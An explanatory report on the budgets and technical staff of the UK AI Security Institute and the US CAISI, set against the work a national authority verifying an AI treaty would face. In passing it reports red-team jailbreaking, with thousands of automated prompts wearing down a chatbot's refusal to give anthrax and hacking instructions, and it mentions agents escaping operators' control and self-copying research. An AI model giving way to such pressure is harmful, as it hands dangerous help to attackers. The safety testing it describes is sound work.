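# Budgets and technical staff of national AI safety bodies compared with the work of verifying an AI treaty

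## What a national AI treaty authority would do, and how to count its money and staff

A national authority is the government body that each member state of a treaty must set up to apply the treaty's rules at home. It gathers declarations from companies and state facilities, enforces the rules and hosts inspectors from abroad. These inspectors form the international inspectorate, the treaty organisation's own staff who check what states have declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked this way since 1997, and proposals for limiting advanced AI by treaty draw on the same arrangement. They would mainly limit frontier models, which are the most capable AI models of their time, and frontier compute. Frontier compute is the large stocks of AI chips, mostly in big data centres, that developers use to train and run those models.

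The AI safety and security institutes that governments have founded since 2023 are the obvious candidates to grow into such authorities. Whether they could do the job depends a good deal on their budgets and number of technical staff, and governments publish both figures in forms that are hard to compare.

### The chemical weapons model

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member state to ban in its own law what the treaty forbids, and to designate or establish a national authority. The authority is the point of contact for other members and for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The OPCW lets each state decide how large its authority should be. One or two people in an existing ministry can be enough for a country with no chemical weapons and little chemical industry, but a country with a large chemical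 industry or a weapons destruction programme may need a standalone agency.

The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority, in the energy ministry, shows what such an authority does. It collects information on certain toxic chemicals from companies, universities and others, and declares it to the OPCW. It also helps OPCW inspectors on their visits, reviews export applications and licenses the use of the most toxic substances. It does not carry out the treaty inspections; according to its guidance for inspected firms, the UK submits detailed declarations every year and the OPCW inspects.

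A national authority also needs staff to host inspectors. India's authority, the NACWC, appoints escort officers who handle the inspectors' reception, lodging, customs clearance and travel, and India has 12 hours from a team's arrival in Delhi to get it to the site. The reasons given for India's chemical weapons law, as reproduced in the legal database Indian Kanoon, also include continuous data collection from plants all over the country and challenge inspections. Challenge inspections can take place at any location at short notice, so someone has to be on call for them.

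A national authority is part of the government whose compliance is in question, which is why treaties add an international inspectorate. This conflict of interest would be worse for AI. *AI needs trust*, a 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that a verifier whose country hosts frontier developers could be lenient with them or use an inspection to spy on their rivals.

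### Where AI treaties stand

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limits frontier AI or provides for inspections of it. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) lists 21 signatories, including the US, the UK and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. It lists no date of entry into force.

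Ratifying the Council of Europe (2024) convention would not change much here. The convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developers train frontier models before releasing them, so this last exclusion covers most of what a treaty on training would need to check.

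Diplomacy elsewhere is at an earlier stage. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would begin talks by November. According to the US Treasury Secretary, the two presidents also reached an understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). UN talks on autonomous weapons ended the same week with a plan for more talks and no firm commitment (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). None of this gives a national authority anything to collect or check, so its likely tasks have to be inferred from draft treaties and the chemical precedent.

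### Five tasks

The authority would first need a register of AI chips and data centres that records who owns the chips, how many there are and where they are, and is updated as firms buy, move and scrap them. The length of the register depends on which hardware the treaty covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first excluding hardware that could not support a large training run, so that owners of personal computers have nothing to report, and then verifying how the remaining chips are used. The paper takes this indirect approach because people do not yet understand the dangers of AI well enough to write a workable ban on dangerous systems themselves.

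Once it had a register, the authority could check declared training runs. A developer would state which chips it used, for how long and for what, and officials would compare the statement with the register, the operator's logs and perhaps the electricity records. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that patterns of power use can help distinguish training from other computing. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further, providing for continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters and for rerunning declared workloads to check their accuracy. It would also allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, so that a cluster could keep serving existing models but could not train a large new one. The treaty's own technical body would coordinate these checks, so a national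 authority might do little more than get the operator's data and engineers ready. Under a weaker treaty, the authority might do most of the checking itself, which would require far more people.

Auditing models is the task closest to what governments already do. Officials would test a frontier model and read the developer's records on it to check whether it meets any capability limits or safeguard requirements the treaty sets.

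Escorting international inspectors would resemble the Indian arrangements, but AI data centres hold trade secrets and sometimes military work, so the draft treaty provides for different procedures for different clusters, depending partly on their national security sensitivity. An escort who must decide on the spot what a visitor may see or plug in needs to understand the equipment. Some of the escorts would therefore have to be technical staff, meaning people who test models, engineer tools or inspect hardware, rather than policy, legal or support staff.

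The last task, investigating suspected breaches, is the hardest to plan for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) collects ways of finding undeclared data centres. Inspectors can visit suspect sites. Suppliers of specialised components have records of what they sold and to whom. Satellite, aerial and infrared images can point to candidate buildings, and checks on building designs, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses, could rule out hidden rooms. According to the paper, spreading training over many small clusters makes the search harder. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a survey, sorts ten methods by whether they need little or no access from the suspected state, its permission, or prior rules on advanced hardware. Satellites and intelligence services would do much of the work that needs no access, and their costs would not appear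 in a national authority's accounts.

### Evaluation is not verification

Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do and how safely it behaves. An evaluator might give a model a hundred hacking problems and record how many it solves. Verification means checking whether a party has kept to an agreed rule, even when that party may be hiding a breach. A verifier therefore cannot assume that the developer has handed over the right model, as an evaluator normally can.

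Amodo, which builds verification tools, gives an example that needs both testing and verification in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. One claim it wants to make checkable is that the model running on a given set of chips is a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. Testing can show that a model passed, but not that the model in the data centre is the one that was tested. It is even less able to show that no one is training a second, undeclared model somewhere else.

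The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also argues that developers' own reports do not remove the need for outside checks. It suggests remedies including audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that can attest to what a developer did, and protection for whistleblowers. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims, and judge that the mechanisms for checking those claims vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

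Today's public AI bodies mostly evaluate models. In Australia, according to the Lowy Institute, the AI Safety Institute is an advisory body with no explicit verification mandate, while a separate office handles nuclear and chemical verification. The country has not connected the two. The difference between evaluation and verification affects any comparison of staff numbers. Model evaluators could move to treaty audits fairly easily, but a body with fifty of them may employ nobody who has ever inspected a server hall.

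### Making budgets comparable

The simplest mistake in comparing bodies' annual budgets is to use a multi-year total for one of them. The same Australian institute has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, so using the total would overstate its annual funding fourfold.

An invented example shows other ways to misread a budget. Suppose a government announces 120 million for AI safety over four years. Of this, 40 million is a loan to a company building a data centre, and 20 million is a one-off sum for fitting out a laboratory. That leaves 60 million, or 15 million a year, for salaries and tests. Dividing the announced total by four would have given 30 million a year.

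The agency may not receive even the 15 million. In the US, Congress often authorises spending in one law and appropriates it in another. An authorisation permits a programme and may name a sum, but only an appropriation lets an agency spend. If the legislature in the example appropriates 9 million for the first year, that year's budget is 9 million, even if the founding law allows more.

A body may get resources that don't appear in its budget, such as free time on a state supercomputer or free use of a developer's models, so two bodies with equal budgets can do very different amounts of testing. Free computing time belongs in a separate entry beside the budget, in chip-hours where the body publishes them, because any price put on it is a guess. Parent ministries often also provide offices, lawyers and payroll staff for free.

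The fairest single measure of a body's budget is the recurring money appropriated for one named year, excluding loans and one-off sums. If a government has published only a multi-year total, the yearly average is an acceptable substitute, provided it is labeled as an average.

### Making headcounts comparable

Staff numbers need the same treatment. The useful unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working year, however many people share it. For example, the press might report that a body has 80 staff when 80 is its hiring target and only 50 people are in post. If ten of them work half-time, the body has 45 FTE. If 15 of those FTE are for policy, law and administration, the body has 30 FTE of technical staff, well under half the reported number.

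Secondees are people on loan from another employer. Their home agency or university may keep paying them, so the host's budget can understate the labour it uses. They may also appear in both organisations' headcounts, so anyone adding up a country's technical staff can count them twice. They belong in the host's total because they work there, with a note that their employer can call them back. Contractors cause the opposite error, because a body that buys its evaluations from outside firms has a large budget and a short staff list.

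### From tasks to staff

To compare the people a state has with the people it would need, the tasks have to become a number of posts. A simple formula does this:

S = (Σ n × d) / D × (1 + o)

S is the total staff required, in full-time equivalents (FTE). For each type of task, n is the number of tasks per year and d is the number of person-days each one takes. Σ means the sum of n × d over all types of task. D is the number of productive days in a person-year, and o is the ratio of support staff to technical staff.

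For example, a small country's authority might check 10 data centres a year at 20 person-days each and audit 4 models at 150 person-days each. The data centres would take 200 person-days and the models 600, or 800 in total. A year has about 260 weekdays, of which perhaps 200 remain for these tasks after holidays, sickness and training, so D is 200 and the authority needs 4 technical people. With one support person for every two technical ones, o is 0.5 and S is 4 × 1.5, or 6.

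A person-day is one person's work for one day. Five people on site for three days use 15 person-days, and preparation and report-writing could easily account for the other 5 in the example. Continuous presence takes far more staff time. Staffing one post around the clock in three shifts uses 1,095 person-days a year, or about five and a half people, not counting support staff. A treaty that required continuous verification by human inspectors rather than instruments would need that many people for every post.

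The least certain term for AI is d, because nobody has yet carried out a treaty audit of a frontier model. If each audit in the example took 300 person-days instead of 150, S would rise from 6 to 10.5. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates have long records of how much work their staff complete in a year, which offer some check on such guesses.

The formula also gives an average, which understates the staff a small authority needs in a busy year. If the same country expects one serious breach investigation every five years, at 500 person-days, the yearly sum rises by 100 person-days and the technical staff from 4 to 4.5. In the year of the investigation, though, the work would occupy 6.5 people. The staff are also not interchangeable, because a specialist in chip networks cannot replace someone who tests models for biological risks. An authority with four or five technical posts would have to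 borrow staff or let its routine checks lapse during the investigation.

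## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government and is among the largest and best-funded public bodies doing so. It is a directorate within a ministry, rather than a separate agency. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI was advancing faster than they had expected, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

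### Funding

AISI started with £100m, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening Japan's own institute that compares it with the British and American ones. The next large sum came in June 2025, when the UK government's Spending Review allotted AISI £240m. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that this is part of £2bn for the government's AI action plan, and the law firm Pinsent Masons also reports the £240m.

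The best source for a yearly figure is the AI Security Institute (AISI) itself, which puts its funding at £66m per financial year. This is plausible, since the £240m would come to £80m a year over three years or £60m a year over four. But AISI does not say which year the £66m covers, so the figure is better read as a typical year's funding than as an appropriation.

AISI's budget has become harder to check against departmental accounts. In July 2026 the government merged AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with the business and trade department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). At the end of November, AISI's website still listed it under the old department.

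On 24 October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120m. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the purpose as testing new systems, research and developing technical standards. It does not specify how many years the money covers or how it will be split between staff, computing and grants. The £120m is probably a total for several years, because the announcement labels other funding as yearly, such as £10m per year to study how AI will change jobs. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) also reported the £120m as a single sum when the Chancellor confirmed it four days later.

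How much AISI can grow depends heavily on how many years the new money covers, which is not stated. The table below adds the new money to the £66m, assuming that spending per head stays at about £330,000 (£66m divided by 200 staff).

| If the £120m runs over | Extra per year | Yearly total | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | £60m | £126m | about 380 |
| 3 years | £40m | £106m | about 320 |
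| 4 years | £30m | £96m | about 290 |

Two larger published totals are easily mistaken for AISI's annual budget. The New York Times reported in May that £360m of government money stood behind AISI. The first £100m and the £240m make £340m, so this is evidently a running total since 2023, and it predates the October increase. The newspaper compared it with about US$10m for the American institute "this year", but on a yearly basis the British figure is about nine times the American one. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget put £500m behind frontier testing and cyber security. That money also pays for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and AISI gets only part of it. A new National Agentic Security Unit has £40m of its own to monitor AI agents that escape their operators' control and to respond to incidents.

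Some of AISI's resources do not appear in its budget. It has priority access to public computing facilities on which the government is spending more than £1.5bn, and AI companies let it use their models before release. However, some of the money AISI handles pays for work by outsiders, to whom it is distributing more than £15m in research grants.

### Staff

Published headcounts for the AI Security Institute (AISI) are roughly consistent, though some cover only technical staff. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, AISI had over 200 staff in September 2025, including 90 specialists, and was aiming for 300. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a news digest summarising remarks by AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, gives about 200 staff in March 2026, of whom roughly 100 were technical experts. In mid-2026 AISI was advertising "over 100 technical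 staff" and describing itself as scaling quickly. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by the AI minister in October, also gives a figure of over a hundred technical experts.

The exception is The New York Times, which reported in May that AISI had roughly 100 employees. Its reporter most likely mistook the number of technical staff for the total.

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 and published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The first warns that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, which seems to be speeding up development. The second says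 that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors call this highly uncertain. Neither passage covers staff or money, so the most recent figures are still the minister's from October for technical staff and the one from March for the total.

Technical staff therefore make up 45 to 50 per cent of AISI. All of these figures are headcounts, and AISI's terms of employment mention people who join on secondment, so the full-time equivalents could be somewhat lower.

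AISI has 1 to 1.2 non-technical staff for each technical employee, compared with 0.5 in the earlier staffing example. With a ratio of 1, the small authority in that example would employ eight people instead of six. A treaty authority might manage with a lower ratio than AISI, whose non-technical staff include policy and strategy teams that advise ministers and work with foreign governments. But it would need lawyers and declarations clerks, which AISI mostly does not.

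Spending comes to about £330,000 a year for each member of staff, or £660,000 for each technical one. Pay explains only part of this.

### Pay and recruitment

AISI pays its technical staff well above ordinary civil service rates. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, lists five salary levels from £65,000 to £145,000 and places the role outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles the base pay. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base, so it comes to about £21,600 a year at that level.

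These numbers put a rough upper limit on staff costs. If all 200 staff earned £145,000, salaries and pensions would cost about £33m, half of the £66m budget. Senior leaders may earn more, and the sum leaves out payroll taxes, but most staff must earn much less. So half the budget or more probably goes on computing, contractors, grants and overheads. A treaty authority that mainly checked declarations and escorted visitors could cost much less per head than AISI, but one that ran its own tests on frontier models might not.

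Even £145,000 is far below what the AI companies offer. Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to The New York Times, and some call their time there a government "tour of duty". AISI instead offers early access to models, freedom from commercial pressure and a direct line to the Prime Minister's office. It describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", and has hired leaders from AI companies and academia. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

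Hiring is nonetheless fairly slow and selective. After the written application, candidates for the August post faced a screening interview, a take-home test and three more interviews. They also needed a security clearance that normally requires five years' residence in the UK. AISI can sometimes employ foreigners, and an American leads one of its testing teams, but the residence rule keeps out most specialists who would have to move to Britain for the job.

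This way of recruiting has brought in people whom a ministry would not normally get, but it would cause two problems for a treaty authority. Staff on temporary appointments leave, and checking a company's declarations each year requires people who remember its earlier ones. Staff may also have ties to the firms they inspect. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Other states would probably want formal conflict-of-interest rules for everyone who handles a treaty audit.

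### What the staff do in a year

AISI tests leading models before and after release. Its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team measures how well models can attack computer networks, work without supervision and do AI research. The team builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to break into, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and with American officials. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. AISI found this spring that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

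AISI's red team plays the attacker, trying to get models to do what their developers have trained them to refuse. With The New York Times present, four of the team's experts pressed a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. It reports such weaknesses to the developers, who try to fix them.

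Other staff study whether models behave as intended, how people can control a model that does not, and how chatbots influence opinions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiles some of these measurements. Its topics include the skills a model would need to copy itself across computers and how models compare with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. In May and June 2026, the institute also released part of its evaluation software, published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, and announced agreements with Germany and Australia.

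At 200 productive days a year each, 100 technical staff can do about 20,000 person-days of work. Those days have to cover all of AISI's research as well as its testing, and AISI does not publish its full methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. The 20,000 figure is therefore an upper limit on what the UK could put into auditing models today, and the real figure must be well below it.

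AISI has done best on speed. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to get access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement. By October it was evaluating the next generation of models, after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

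All of this access is voluntary, so the companies decide what AISI sees. AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models, according to The New York Times. The AI Security Institute, however, says that close collaboration with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts may be true of different companies or different details.

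### The argument over powers

By October 2026 this had become a political problem. OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported growing pressure on governments to regulate. Writing in The House, a magazine about Parliament, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping the UK in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents, but thought its position was delicate as calls for regulation grew.

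The argument for giving AISI powers is that companies can currently refuse its tests, and those in a hurry or with something to hide have the most reason to. AISI also cannot stop a release, whatever it finds. Liam Byrne, an MP, raised a related problem with the Prime Minister on 30 November, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If developers can edit what evaluators publish, Parliament and the public learn only what developers are willing to disclose.

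However, the voluntary arrangement has achieved a good deal. Developers show AISI unreleased models, fix the weaknesses it finds and send the models back for retesting. They might be less open with an official who could fine them, and would probably send lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend. Some of AISI's researchers might leave if their work became enforcement. Nobody has tested these concerns in the UK, and a company that wants to sell its models there would still have to deal with a regulator. But losing early access would hurt AISI, since most of its influence depends on that access.

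The government has so far left both options open. Narayan recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. The minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office said it would look at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses under a cyber security bill. Burnham went on to call for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check developers, perhaps from inside the companies, but for now is asking the companies to cooperate and offering them AISI's help.

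AISI has about a hundred experts but no statutory powers, the opposite of the problem in the factory story. For a treaty, a missing law is easier to fix than missing experts. A treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention would oblige the UK to pass the law, whereas AISI took nearly two years to hire its first 90 specialists, even with strong political backing and unusually high pay.

### What would carry over to a treaty

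AISI could take on model auditing sooner than the other four tasks of a national authority. Its staff already know how to measure dangerous capabilities and defeat safeguards, and they have the software to do so. They would also have to confirm that the model they received is the one the developer runs, which would require training records that, at least by one account, companies do not now show them.

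Much less would carry over to the chip register and the checks on training runs. None of the seven research areas that the AI Security Institute lists as examples concerns chips or data centres. The closest is its work on whether a model could copy itself to other computers, which requires more knowledge of software and networks than of hardware. AISI may have a few people who could inspect a server hall, but it has shown no sign of having a team for this. Its security-cleared staff could help escort foreign inspectors, but using them this way would be expensive.

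The UK could give AISI only part of the verification work. A separate authority, like the one it has for chemical weapons, could handle declarations and visits and borrow AISI's testers for audits. This would partly preserve AISI's informal dealings with developers, but the UK would need a second staff, with its own engineers to deal with the hardware.

Burnham's idea of placing experts inside the companies would take roughly eight AISI staff. This assumes two people at each of three developers every weekday, which is six posts for 260 days, or 1,560 person-days a year, and 200 productive days per person. AISI could spare eight of its hundred, but they would be among the most experienced and would also be needed for urgent tests like the one on Mythos.

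Hardware expertise may come from outside the institute. In October the Cabinet Office named "AI verification", the checking of claims about how developers have built and tested their systems, as a field in which Britain could lead. It promised details of its support in the coming months, but has not yet committed a budget or any posts.

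## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the American government, much as AISI does for the British government, but on a far smaller budget. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its current emphasis on national security and foreign AI. Its name changed again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but nearly all the documents on its budget and staff call it CAISI.

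CAISI cannot compel a company to show it anything, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, provide for tests before release. An article in the AI news publication Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but it also has far fewer people than AISI to look for vulnerabilities.

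### The published budgets

For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress provided at least $55m for NIST's work on AI and let CAISI have up to $10m. Federal Budget IQ quotes these figures from the statement accompanying the spending law, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cites them in a letter asking Congress for more. President Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), so CAISI's allocation was not final until nearly four months into the fiscal year.

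Another common figure, $15m, includes borrowed money. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, CAISI had a $10m loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Half the loan plus the $10m appropriation makes $15m for 2026. CAISI's recurring appropriated budget was $10m at most. The loan was due to run out in September 2026, which would leave CAISI with a third less to spend unless Congress made up the difference.

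The administration has asked to increase CAISI's budget by $16m in 2027, from a base of $11m to $27m, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, gives the increase as $17m and the total as $28m. The extra $1m is most likely an inflation allowance for all of NIST's AI work. NIST has requested $73m for that work in 2027, which is $17m more than the $56m it has for 2026, but only about $16m more once the 2026 figure is adjusted for inflation. The better figure for CAISI is therefore $27m.

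Congress has not agreed to either amount. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15m for CAISI in its report on the 2027 spending bill. That would have to cover a new grant programme for securing AI chips and verifying their location, so not all of the extra $5m could go on staff. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November. Congress has passed a stopgap bill to fund the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgaps normally hold agencies to the previous year's rate, which fits the $10m a year that ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) gave in November.

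Separately, Congress is considering how much spending to authorise for CAISI, though an authorisation permits spending without providing any money. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20m insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100m, then withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that currently limits such bills to $20m. A broader AI bill that Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan would also authorise $100m, but they had not introduced it when Transformer wrote about it.

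| Amount | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10m | 2026 appropriation | Law |
| About $15m | The same, plus half of a two-year loan | 2026 only |
| $27m (or $28m) | Administration's 2027 request | Not enacted |
| Up to $15m | House committee's 2027 recommendation | Not enacted |
| $20m a year | Authorisation for 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee |
| $100m a year | Larger authorisation | Amendment withdrawn; separate bill in draft |

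### How many people work there

NIST's budget tables include CAISI only in the total for all of NIST's AI work, which is 93 positions and $56m for 2026. NIST expects those positions to provide 82 full-time equivalents, after allowing for vacancies and part-year service.

Only some of these 93 positions are CAISI's. In a presentation on its AI programmes, NIST (2026) divides the work between CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory, a much larger part of NIST with its own AI programme. CAISI's $11m base is about a fifth of the money in the AI line, and most of the positions probably belong to the laboratory.

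The 34 positions that the 2027 request would add are a better guide, because the whole increase is for CAISI. They would cost $16.05m, or about $472,000 each. Three are administrative posts with salaries of $77,771, and the rest pay either $143,913 or $169,279. NIST assumes that the posts would take time to fill and would supply only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year, at a cost of about $5.1m in pay and benefits. Another $5.1m would go on research contracts and other services from outside the government, $1.9m on communications and utilities, and $1.8m on equipment. Grants, supplies and smaller items make up the rest. If all 34 people worked a full year, pay and benefits would come to about $200,000 each, so more than half of the $472,000 would go on other expenses.

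About 29 of the 34 posts on NIST's list are technical, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive cyber operations. None of the job titles refers to chips or data centres.

CAISI's present headcount has to be estimated. Older figures put it at about 30 people, with a target of 80. The budget and Transformer's remark that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff offer some checks on this:

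| Basis for the estimate | CAISI staff |
|---|---|
| Older published figure | About 30 |
| CAISI's share of NIST's AI money, applied to the 93 positions | About 18 |
| $11m at $472,000 per post | About 23 |
| $15m at $350,000 per person, IFP's staff cost, with nothing left for computing or contracts | About 43 |
| Less than a third of AISI's 200 staff | Below 67 |

About 30 is still the best single estimate of CAISI's staff. The number could be higher if it includes people NIST does not employ, since NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers and non-profit collaborators as well as job applicants. It could also be lower, since ABC News reports that staff have left but not how many.

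If the technical share is the same as in the planned posts, about 25 of CAISI's 30 current staff are technical. They could do about 5,000 person-days of work a year, a quarter of AISI's upper limit. Filling all 34 new posts would roughly double that capacity, but CAISI would still have only about 64 people, short of the old target of 80.

More money would not necessarily bring in these people quickly. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST $51m for AI, and NIST committed only $38m of it. Its 81 AI positions that year amounted to 67 full-time equivalents. Federal pay is one obstacle. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The House bill would also limit how many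 "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too, because nobody had settled on the right number.

With the increase, NIST aims for CAISI to publish eight rapid testing reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. The request assigns $11m a year to rapid testing, so each additional report in 2027 would cost about $2.75m. This overstates the cost of a test, because some of the work would not lead to a published report.

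### What a fully equipped centre would cost

IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of what CAISI needs. It puts the cost at $26m a year for a "limited" centre and $84m for an "equipped" one that could carry out all of CAISI's tasks under the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. IFP based its staffing estimates on interviews with people at leading evaluation organisations and comparisons with bodies such as AISI.

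The model starts from CAISI's tasks, which IFP sorts into four groups. The equipped centre costs $52m in total: $24.6m for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7m for running evaluations and monitoring AI progress, $10.2m for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5m for bringing AI experts into government.

IFP puts the cost of each employee at about $350,000, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and the cost of running the organisation. The multiplier comes from NIST's spending in 2025. IFP acknowledges that using the same salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. At this rate, $52m pays for about 148 people.

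IFP then adds one leadership, operations or other support post for every six to ten technical staff. It adds 10 per cent for other overheads, then 10 per cent of the resulting sum for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. Applying these steps to the $52m gives between $74m and $79m, depending on the support ratio. That is a little short of $84m, so the full model probably includes other posts or costs. An equipped centre would have about 165 to 185 staff, slightly fewer than AISI has now, and the limited one would have about 50 to 60.

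IFP says that its support ratio resembles AISI's, but about half of AISI's staff are not technical. IFP has probably already counted policy staff in the four groups of tasks, so its ratio covers only the people who support those groups. Using one support post for every six to ten technical posts in the staffing formula would therefore leave out most of the policy and legal staff that a treaty authority needs.

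The computing allowance may also be too low. If the base is about $71m, the 8 per cent allowance is $5.7m a year. IFP says that finding out the most a model can do requires repeated experiments with the software around it, and that staff have to read hundreds of pages of output to see how the model reached its answers. Longer tests of more capable AI agents would increase the computing bill and the hours of reading. But IFP also says that test suites can last for years, so the engineers who build them could later move to running them. Other departments could share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

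The limited centre would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. It would have little time for industry or foreign partners. Its cost is close to the administration's $27m request, but IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both of which were much better at cyberattacks than earlier models.

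The $84m covers evaluation and standards, not treaty verification. It includes no staff to keep a register of chips, check declared training runs at data centres or escort foreign inspectors. Some of the posts would still be useful to a treaty authority. The people who run evaluations could audit models, and those who study foreign AI projects with the intelligence agencies might help to investigate suspected breaches. But the $84m covers only roughly one of a national authority's five tasks and the start of another.

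CAISI would also need a different mandate. NIST says CAISI's current duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A treaty authority would have to help foreign inspectors check American companies.

### Why the British budget is six or eight times larger

Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News reports about eight times. The ratios differ mostly because the two outlets use different figures for CAISI. Transformer uses $15m, which includes the loan, and ABC News uses $10m. AISI's £66m a year is about $88m at an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, which is 5.9 times Transformer's figure and 8.8 times ABC's. The second ratio falls to eight if AISI's budget is nearer $80m.

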